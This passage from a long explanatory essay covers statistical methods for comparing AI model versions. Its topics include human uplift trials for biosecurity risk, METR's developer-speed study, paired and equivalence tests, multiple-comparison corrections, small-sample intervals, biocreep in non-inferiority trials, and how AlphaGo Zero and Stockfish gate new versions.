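Suppose last year's participants succeeded 50% of the time with the old model, and this year's succeed 55% of the time with the new one. If this year's participants would have reached 54% with the old model, the real gain is 1 point instead of 5. Including a no-AI group in both years doesn't correct for this, because better AI skills don't help people who have no AI. That group could stay at 20% while the old model's measured uplift rises from 30 points to 34.

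The model can also change during a long trial, even if its name stays the same. One interviewee, who studied cybersecurity, noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, the group has effectively used two different models.

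In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Participants could also switch freely between three companies' models. The trial therefore measures how access to the leading models of summer 2025 affected novices, but it can't isolate the effect of any one model.

A stored copy of the old model is the best protection, because the developer can then run both versions side by side with new participants. Failing that, a reader at least needs to know exactly what the earlier trial tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that they developed with 23 experts from government, industry and research. Among other things, a report should give:

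- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- how the researchers recruited the people in the human baseline, and how those people performed
- the uncertainty of the results
- which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the researchers registered this in advance

The main checklist covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks and gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, but these items apply to both. Safeguards matter a great deal when comparing versions. If last year's trial switched them off and this year's left them on, a more capable model could seem less helpful just because it refuses more often. The standard makes such differences visible, but McCaslin and colleagues stress that it covers only reporting quality, so a well-reported trial can still have a contaminated control group.

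### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR (2026) ran into several of these problems when it repeated a study of how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks.

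| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter would be statistically significant if the two results were independent. It is still poor evidence of how much AI tools improved, because the later study lost some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

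If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the trial underestimates the time AI saves. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, those tasks make up only a third of the ones submitted, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

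METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

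METR is now considering several changes:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept working without AI.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their real work.
- Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks would remove much of the incentive to hold tasks back. It would also deter even more people from joining and reduce the study's power, because each developer would no longer serve as their own comparison.
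- Questionnaires, records of real AI use and tests of agents working alone avoid the need for a no-AI group, but none of them directly measures how the same work would have gone without AI.

Participants should refuse less often when a trial compares two model versions, because nobody has to work without AI. They might still refuse if the old model is so much worse that they resent having to use it, but then the gain is probably not small.

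### A null result that leaves much open

Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three of these tasks.

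Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people, making no difference or more than doubling their success rate.

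The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

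The other results lean towards a modest benefit. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was on one basic task, which 68.8% of participants completed with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (p = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test was one-sided, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and leaving out people with poor attendance partly undoes the random assignment.

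After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end is coincidentally the same as in the main result). The model also gave an 86% probability that AI helps at all, which would be a weak basis for either alarm or reassurance.

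Measuring partial progress was more informative. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the step. The 22 results aren't independent, because they come from the same people and nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones, but they suggest that AI helped people start and make progress even when they didn't finish.

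Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether AI helped them. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

### A trial that measures two kinds of help

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a trial by Amazon that made different compromises. Instead of doing laboratory work, 527 non-experts wrote plans for scenarios in four dangerous fields, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the model. The trial had three groups, but none used a predecessor:

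| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with internet only | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans with internet only | – |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | – |

Comparing the first-day plans shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, while comparing the crossover group's two plans shows whether it helps them improve an existing one. The second comparison is paired, so differences in ability between participants largely cancel out. But no group revised its plan without the model, so the measured improvement includes whatever people would have gained from a second day of work. If the control-only group had returned to revise its plans with the internet alone, the trial could have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra day.

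Grading plans takes days instead of weeks, so the trial can include more people, and a score on a scale carries more information than success or failure. But a convincing plan may not work, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that strong performance on paper can exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

Gupta and colleagues declared that the model gives material uplift only if, on at least one measure, both comparisons were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests and both improvements covered at least 10% of the scale. One of the four fields met this rule. The minimum size keeps trivial differences from counting, but requiring two significant results makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, both would reach significance only 64% of the time when the uplift was real.

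The correction lowers the power further. With 20 measures, if an uncorrected test would detect an effect 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 41% of the time. Some correction is reasonable when any single measure can trigger the finding, but a field that fails this rule may still have substantial uplift.

Amazon then added safeguards, repeated the test, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits. This result doesn't show how far the uplift fell. Measuring that would require comparing the two versions directly.

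### The dispute over power

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should have at least 95% power at the 5% significance level, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They would make a trial large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in people's performance. If the result isn't significant, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims the model is safe. This test checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

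How demanding this is depends almost entirely on the effect of concern. The first three rows use the success rate of Hong and colleagues' internet group:

| Increase to detect | Success rates | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6.6% to 33% | about 53 |
| Threefold | 6.6% to 19.8% | about 160 |
| Twofold | 6.6% to 13.2% | about 530 |
| New model against old in the three-group example | 50% to 55% | about 2,590 |

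Their trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect, and its interval, which ends at 2.62, counts against an effect of that size. Detecting a doubling would take a trial about seven times as large. The same null result can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on the effect size researchers want to rule out, which they have to choose beforehand.

A fivefold increase is also an awkward standard for tasks that many people can already do. If more than 20% succeed without AI, a fivefold increase is impossible because the success rate can't exceed 100%. In the three-group example, the new model raises the success rate from 20% to 55%. This is only a 2.75-fold increase, even though the model helps more than a third of users succeed.

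When nobody succeeds without AI, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and take this as a sign that the model has created a new ability. In a small trial, the lack of unaided successes can easily be luck. If 6.6% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of ten will contain no successes about half the time.

A trial planned for high power can still be underpowered if its assumptions are wrong. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power but got far less because the tasks were harder than expected. They acknowledge that a larger pilot would have helped.

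Romero-Severson and colleagues take the opposite view. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees attempted a three-day laboratory task, five with only the internet and five with OpenAI's o1 model as well. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After two attempts, four with AI and three without it had finished. They concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such trials, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead describe in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong.

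The researchers are right that testing for significance is nearly pointless with ten people. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least as wide as theirs would occur about half the time. By watching closely, they also learned things that a success rate would have hidden. In earlier sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see the equipment kept telling volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist. A developer can act on a finding like that whatever the average effect is.

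But differences between people are a reason to run larger trials and assign participants at random. Without a comparison that allows for chance, we can't tell whether AI users succeeded because of the model or because their group happened to include three capable people. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift trials don't currently have to support yes-or-no decisions. But Amazon's trial informed a release decision, and a developer making such a decision needs to know how large the effect could be.

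Their rule for sample size is too lenient. They suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the probability that a determined attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% probability means 100 people. They reason partly that such a trial could detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a trial with 100 people has a 37% chance of missing an event that rare, and it would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

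The two approaches work well together. A trial can be large enough to detect a stated effect on its main outcome, report an interval that shows which effects remain possible, and record each step in detail. Hong and colleagues did all three, and the records were more informative than the main outcome.

Both groups of researchers accept that developers can't repeat a large human trial for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. Romero-Severson and colleagues would use a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then build benchmarks that test those points. Either approach could give early warning of a large jump. But errors in a handful of trials carry over into any formula fitted to them. When a single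 trial's interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, the forecast is too imprecise to distinguish two versions whose users succeed 50% and 55% of the time.

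## Reading the result

After a test, the developer has to reach a verdict from the observed gain and the interval around it. In the running example, the observed gain is 2 points and the standard error of the paired comparison is about 1.75 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points.

Two of the four possible verdicts depend on a margin, the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore. In this case the margin is 2 points, the company's break-even gain.

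| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better | The whole 95% interval is above zero | +0.6 to +7.4 |
| Worse | The whole 95% interval is below zero | −5.0 to −0.8 |
| Close enough to treat as equal | The whole 90% interval is between −2 and +2 | −1.2 to +1.6 |
| Undecided | None of the above | −1.4 to +5.4 |

The result in the running example is inconclusive, which is different from showing that there was no gain. A true gain of 4 points would fit the result exactly as well as no gain, because both are 2 points from the estimate.

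Some results fit two verdicts. If both intervals lie between +0.3 and +1.5, the new model is better, but not by enough to justify switching.

### Why overlapping error bars do not settle the matter

Developers often publish each model's score with its own interval, and readers check whether the two intervals overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists this as a common practice that does not show whether the top model is really the best.

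If the new model had scored 84% instead of 82%, its interval (80.8% to 87.2%) would overlap the old model's (76.5% to 83.5%). But the paired interval for the gain would run from +0.6 to +7.4 points, so the verdict would be "better". On 500 questions, separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 6.9 points, twice the 3.4 points a paired test requires.

If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant. This shortcut fails for charts whose error bars show one standard error on each side, because those bars are about half as long.

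A reader can use the earlier formula for the paired variance to calculate the paired interval without the individual answers, given both scores, the number of questions and the correlation between the two models' results. Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation next to the scores.

### Showing that two models are about equal

A significance test assumes that the models are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least the margin, so the developer needs evidence to call them equal. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

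1. Fix the margin before seeing any scores.
2. Test whether the new model is less than 2 points worse. Add 2 to the observed gain and divide by the standard error. The test passes if the result is above 1.645.
3. Test whether the new model is less than 2 points better. Subtract the observed gain from 2 and divide by the standard error. The result again has to be above 1.645.
4. Treat the models as equal only if both tests pass.

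Running two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test has its own 5% error rate. The tests don't have to split a single 5% between them, because the true gain can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

In the running example, step 2 gives 4 / 1.75, or about 2.3, which passes. Step 3 gives zero, which fails. This test could never have shown that the models are equal, because even with an observed gain of zero, the 90% interval would extend 2.9 points each way. No result can pass with a 2-point margin unless the test has more than about 1,040 questions.

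A developer who wants an 80% chance of confirming that two equal models differ by less than 2 points needs:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.154 / 0.02² ≈ 3,300 questions

The 1.28 gives each one-sided test a 90% chance of passing, so both pass about 80% of the time. If the new model is actually 1 point better, testing on the same 3,300 questions will confirm equivalence only about 43% of the time, even though the difference is within the margin.

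The margin has to be fixed in advance because it can change the conclusion. With a margin of 5 points, the two versions in the running example would count as equivalent, since the 90% interval for their difference runs from −0.9 to +4.9.

Often the developer only needs to show that the new model is not much worse, for example because it is cheaper to run. A non-inferiority test does this with step 2 alone. The new model in the running example passes, so the developer can rule out a loss of 2 points or more, even though the test can't establish a gain. If the models are equal, this test needs about 2,400 questions for 80% power. Passing it is reasonable evidence for one release, but small losses can add up when a developer repeats the decision for every new version.

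This test suits the Ruby on Rails comparison because the new model cost about half as much to run. It passed 58 of 63 runs, and the old model passed 57. If the runs are independent, the 90% interval for the gain starts at about −6.7 points, which rules out a loss of 7 points but not one of 5. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a failed run costs.

### Why significant gains are often too large

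Suppose the true gain is 1 point and the standard error is 1.75 points. An observed gain has to reach 3.4 points to be significant, which happens in about 8% of tests. Every significant gain is therefore at least 3.4 times the true gain, and the average is about 4.2 times. In another 0.6% of tests, the new model seems significantly worse, so about one in 15 significant results has the wrong sign.

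Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. They recommend calculating how likely a significant result is to have the wrong sign and by what factor it is likely to exaggerate the true effect. Both calculations need a guess at the true effect from outside the test, such as the gains of earlier releases. The observed gain is unsuitable as the guess because the calculations are meant to check its reliability.

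The exaggeration nearly disappears when a test is large enough to detect the gain reliably. With the same standard error and a true gain of 5 points, the test has about 82% power, and statistically significant gains average about 5.6 points.

In the blog post *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) recommends the method to others but says he would not typically use it himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, because the original article recommends the calculations far more forcefully, both before and after data collection.

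The bias appears whenever people see only the gains that passed a threshold, whether or not anyone calculates these errors. A developer should therefore publish the interval for every comparison, including the disappointing ones. Rerunning both models on fresh questions removes the bias, just as it does for a baseline chosen for its top score, provided the developer reports the second result however it turns out.

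### Testing on many benchmarks

Developers usually test a new model on many benchmarks at once. If nothing has changed, each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. With 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

Suppose a new model improves on five benchmarks, with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and shows no significant change on the other 15.

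Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm across the 20 tests to 5%. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Here the smallest, 0.001, passes, but the next, 0.004, is above 0.0026, so only one gain is statistically significant.

False-discovery control limits the expected *share* of false alarms among the gains the developer announces. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the limit for each p-value is its rank times 0.05/20. The developer accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit and all smaller ones. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.009, is below its limit of 0.010, and no larger one is within its limit, so the developer counts four gains.

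The simplest alternative is to name one primary benchmark in advance and test only that one at the full 5% level.

| Method | Gains that count | What stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | The false-alarm rate of each benchmark separately |
| Holm | 1 | The chance of any false alarm among the 20 |
| False-discovery control | 4 | The expected share of false alarms among the announced gains |
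| One primary benchmark | 1 or 0 | The chance of a false alarm on that benchmark |

A single primary measure suits a release decision, because the developer has to answer only one question. False-discovery control suits a search for areas where the model has changed, since a few false leads do little harm. Holm's correction is best when the developer wants to announce several gains and be confident that every one is real.

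Strict corrections for multiple comparisons require much larger tests. The first benchmark to pass Holm's correction needs about 1.9 times as many questions for 80% power, or about 5,700 instead of 3,000 for a 2-point gain. When Kotawala corrected for all 40 leaderboard comparisons, the number of unresolved pairs rose from 11 to 14. With false-discovery control, no gap above 5 points lost significance.

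If all 20 benchmarks matter, their average is a good primary measure. With 500 questions each and independent errors, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.4 points, so the developer can detect an average gain of 1.1 points. The average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, so the individual results are still worth publishing.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks when a benchmark measures dangerous abilities. For these benchmarks, they ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and intervals.

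### Intervals for small tests

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average score relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. If a model gets all 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true score by simulating 80,000 sets of right-or-wrong results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the existing results, also did badly.

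For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. For the model that got 20 out of 20 right, both intervals have a lower bound of about 84%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the usual interval unreliable. It reports that the Wilson interval's coverage is mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, but falls to 89% in an extreme case with 11 items and a true score of 95%.

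For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two models. Arawjo disputes this because, in simulations of tests with up to 100 items, an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, gave fewer false alarms, and was much faster to calculate. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

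The Bonett–Price interval is easy to calculate. The developer adds one imaginary win for each model and two questions to the total, then uses the ordinary paired formula. Suppose two models disagree on only four of a test's 30 questions, and the new model wins all four. The ordinary interval for the gain runs from +1.2 to +25.5 points, which looks significant because it excludes zero. The adjusted interval runs from −1.9 to +26.9, which includes zero. An exact calculation supports the more cautious result, since two equal models would split four disagreements this unevenly one time in eight.

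Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal approximations work well with thousands of questions, and they deliberately set no cut-off. The running example seems large enough. Kotawala simulated paired tests with 500 questions, and all five methods, including McNemar's test and the bootstrap, had false-alarm rates within about 1 percentage point of the intended 5%.

Questions that share a source can also make intervals too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points when each set used 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it used 10 templates with 10 variants of each. The ordinary intervals hardly changed in width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

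Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Estimating the correlation within templates from separate problems, and widening the intervals accordingly, brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. When comparing two versions, one could estimate the correlation of the *differences* from the last few releases.

### When an AI judge produced the scores

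If the scores come from a biased judge, an interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. Researchers often check that the judge agrees with human raters and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found that this can produce many false alarms even when agreement is high. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge's scores contain little random noise, a small, consistent bias is more likely to show up as a difference between models.

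Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's bias with a random sample of human ratings. Suppose the judge puts the new model 5 points ahead over 2,000 prompts. On 100 randomly chosen prompts, the judge's gap is 3 points larger than the human raters' gap. In the simplest version of the method, the corrected gain is 2 points, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in the 3-point correction.

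In Arawjo's simulations, nine standard tests corrected this way kept their false-alarm rates close to 5%. The tests lose this protection if people choose which answers to label, for example by picking the interesting ones.

### What Bayesian estimates add

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the new model is better, which a 95% interval does not. Bowyer and colleagues consider this one of the method's main benefits. The analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible gain was before the test.

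They use priors that treat every level of performance as equally plausible, so that the results depend only on the benchmark. With a similarly neutral prior on the gain, the new model in the running example has about an 87% chance of being better than its predecessor and a 50% chance of exceeding the 2-point break-even. However, a neutral prior does not correct exaggerated gains, because the best estimate is still the observed gain.

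A prior based on earlier releases can correct inflated estimates. Suppose past gains averaged 1 point with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The estimate in the running example then shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. The chance that the new model is better hardly changes, at 89%, but the chance that it exceeds break-even falls to 31%. An observed gain of 4 points would be statistically significant, but the prior would shrink it to 2.3.

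For a company deciding whether to switch, these probabilities are more useful than a p-value. But they depend on the prior, and a developer who expects a breakthrough could choose one that favors the new model. Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors partly for this reason. A developer who uses one should choose it before the test and also publish the result obtained with a neutral prior.

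### Checking the figures from a release

The November scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reported by Tabletowo and IBTimes UK, mentioned at the start, show how much a reader can conclude from published figures alone. The calculation for the first two comparisons in this table assumes that each task is either right or wrong and uses Wang's rule of thumb for the paired variance.

| Test | Comparison | Gap for Astra | Significant only if |
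|---|---|---|---|
| Business processes | Astra 52.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% | +1.0 | the test has at least 9,600 tasks |
| Drawing 3D parts | Astra 82.5%, Fable 5.2 83.5% | −1.0 | the test has at least 5,400 tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, 122 tasks | Astra against its predecessor | +5.2 | the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation below 0.29 |

None of these scores is conclusive by itself. Tests of long professional tasks rarely have thousands of items, so the two 1-point gaps are probably too small to distinguish from chance. The 5.2-point gain would be convincing if Astra improved a little on most tasks, because the standard deviation of the per-task differences would be small, but it would be weak evidence if Astra did much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

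To judge the gaps, a reader also needs to know the number of runs per task, the harness and spending limit for each model, and the source of the competitor's scores. The reader needs to know how many other benchmarks OpenAI ran too, since a developer can choose which results to highlight.

Artificial Analysis' September results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were easier to judge, because the number of tasks and runs was known.

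### A reporting checklist

For each comparison, a developer should publish:

- the exact versions of both models, with their harnesses, settings and spending limits, and who ran each one
- the number of questions, the number of separate sources they come from, and the number of runs per question
- the observed gain with its standard error and 95% interval, and the method used for the interval if the test has fewer than a few hundred questions
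- the correlation between the two models' scores or, for right-or-wrong questions, how many each model won
- the margin and the primary measure, with the date on which the developer fixed them
- the minimum detectable effect
- every benchmark the developer ran, including those without a gain, with corrected and uncorrected p-values
- for judged comparisons, the judge model and the size of the random sample that people checked
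- the verdict: better, worse, close enough to treat as equal, or undecided
- the question-by-question results, or a way for outside researchers to get them if the questions have to stay private

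## Testing every new version in a long line

Each verdict in the previous section applies to a single comparison. A developer who releases a version every two months makes six such comparisons a year. Changes too small to detect in any one of them can add up to a large gain or loss.

### How small changes add up

Suppose five successive versions each improve by 1 point, raising the score from 80% to 85%. On the 500-question benchmark, a paired test of each version against its predecessor has about an 8% chance of detecting the gain. About two times in three, none of the five tests will detect a gain. Comparing the last version with the original on the same 500 questions would detect the 5-point gain about four times in five.

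That figure assumes that the two models' scores still have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation may be lower for versions far apart in the line. If their scores were independent, the test would detect the gain only about 55% of the time, which is still far better than 8%.

Adding up the five observed gains works only if the developer stores every version's answers to the same questions. The scores of the middle versions then cancel out, and the sum equals the direct comparison. If each release gets 500 fresh questions, the errors accumulate, and the standard error of the sum is about 3.9 points instead of 1.75.

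Losses accumulate in the same way. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin allows each release to be up to 2 points worse than the last, so five releases can lose up to 10 points. A larger test doesn't prevent this. With 20,000 questions, a version that is truly 1 point worse than its predecessor passes about 97.5% of the time, because its loss is within the margin. Five such versions in a row would all pass about 88% of the time, leaving users with a model 5 points worse than the original.

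The remedy is to measure the margin from a fixed reference. If every version has to stay within 2 points of the same old model, the total allowed loss is 2 points, however many releases there are. A later version that is clearly better can become the new reference, but a worse one never should.

### What medicine calls biocreep

Medical researchers have worried about this problem for years. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe biocreep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials.

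Regulators try to prevent it by limiting the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* explains that a new drug typically has to keep at least half of the old drug's effect, and that any loss must be too small to matter to patients. But keeping half of the effect is a weak guarantee over a long line of drugs. If each of five successive drugs kept only half the effect of the one before, the fifth would keep about 3% of the original effect. The paper, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not protect against an average loss of effect.

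Biocreep can occur only if each new treatment is tested against just the latest one and the margin allows it to be somewhat worse. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found both conditions in comparisons of stents and artificial valves from different manufacturers. Many of these trials had relative margins above 1.5, which would accept a device with 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the one it was compared with. Three successive increases of that size would more than triple the number of bad outcomes.

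Mixing the groups makes biocreep more likely. Contamination shrinks the measured difference between the groups, as in the trials with human users. In a non-inferiority trial, this hides a loss, so the new treatment tends to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A developer would have the same problem if the new model's servers sent a tenth of its requests to the old model during busy hours.

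An insensitive test has a similar effect. *Through the looking glass* points out that a trial unable to distinguish a good drug from a useless one will produce similar results for both, which counts as success in a non-inferiority trial. A saturated benchmark likewise gives better and worse AI models similar scores.

The medical literature suggests several remedies:

- *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo.
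- *Through the looking glass* reports that the European regulator suggests adding a placebo group where possible, so that the trial also shows whether it can detect an effective drug.
- The heart review argues that a loss is acceptable only in exchange for a demonstrated benefit. Dissolving stents passed several non-inferiority trials on the strength of benefits that seemed plausible in theory and later failed to appear.

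In clinical trials, a placebo group is often unethical when a life-saving treatment already exists. Running an old model on a benchmark harms nobody, so AI developers can include a version known to be 5 points worse in every non-inferiority test. If the test can't detect that version's deficit, a passing result for the new version isn't good evidence of non-inferiority.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

Game-playing systems have the most developed methods for testing long lines of versions, because versions can play each other thousands of times and every game has a clear result. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. The best network so far produced the games used to train a newer one. Every 1,000 training steps, the newer network played 400 games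 against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

A candidate therefore needed at least 221 wins. The chance of passing depends on its true win rate:

| True win rate against the best network | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 10% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate rejected most small improvements, but they weren't lost, because training continued from the newest network whether or not it passed. The best network stayed in place as a fixed reference until a candidate beat it. If, starting from the best network, three successive versions each won 52% of games against the one before, the third would win about 56% against the best network and pass nearly two-thirds of the time.

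AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, had no such gate. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) explain that it keeps one network, updates it continually instead of waiting for each round to finish, and always plays the training games with the latest version. AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so the gate was not essential. The result doesn't isolate the gate's effect, though, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

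Dropping the gate makes sense in training because a bad update only produces some poor games, and later updates can correct the damage. A company that ships a bad version to its customers has no such protection, so AlphaZero's example is a poor argument for skipping release tests.

### How Stockfish tests a small change

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers improve one small change at a time. They measure its strength on the Elo rating scale, where a 2-point lead means an expected score of 50.29%, counting a draw as half a win. PavelChess writes in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* that a good change usually adds 0.5 to 2 points.

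About half of the games in these tests end in draws, so the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.35. A test of fixed size that detects a 2-Elo gain, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, needs:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.35² / 0.00288² ≈ 160,000 games

Most changes turn out to be useless, and it would be wasteful to play 160,000 games with each. Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, uses a sequential probability ratio test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough:

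1. Choose two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 Elo.
2. Choose the error rates. With 5% for each error, the stopping limits are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94.
3. As results arrive, calculate how many times more likely they are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and take the logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio.
4. Accept the change if the ratio reaches 2.94, reject it if the ratio reaches −2.94, and otherwise keep playing.

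At the upper limit, the results are 19 times more likely if the change adds 2 Elo than if it adds nothing. For the same standard deviation of 0.35, the test performs as follows:

| True gain | Chance of acceptance | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 Elo | under 0.1% | 29,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 78,000 |
| 1 Elo | 50% | 128,000 |
| 2 Elo | 95% | 78,000 |
| 4 Elo | over 99.9% | 29,000 |

The test saves the most games when a change is clearly good or clearly bad. A change whose effect is halfway between the hypotheses takes longest, and an unlucky test can run past 160,000 games. The test is better for deciding whether to accept a change than for measuring its gain, because tests that stop on a lucky streak exaggerate the gain.

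Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes two refinements. Fishtest estimates unknown quantities, such as the variance, from the games. It also expresses the hypotheses in normalised Elo, which divides the gain by the variability of the results, so that a test's expected length doesn't depend on how many games end in draws. In the tests below, 2 points of normalised Elo equal roughly 1 point of ordinary Elo.

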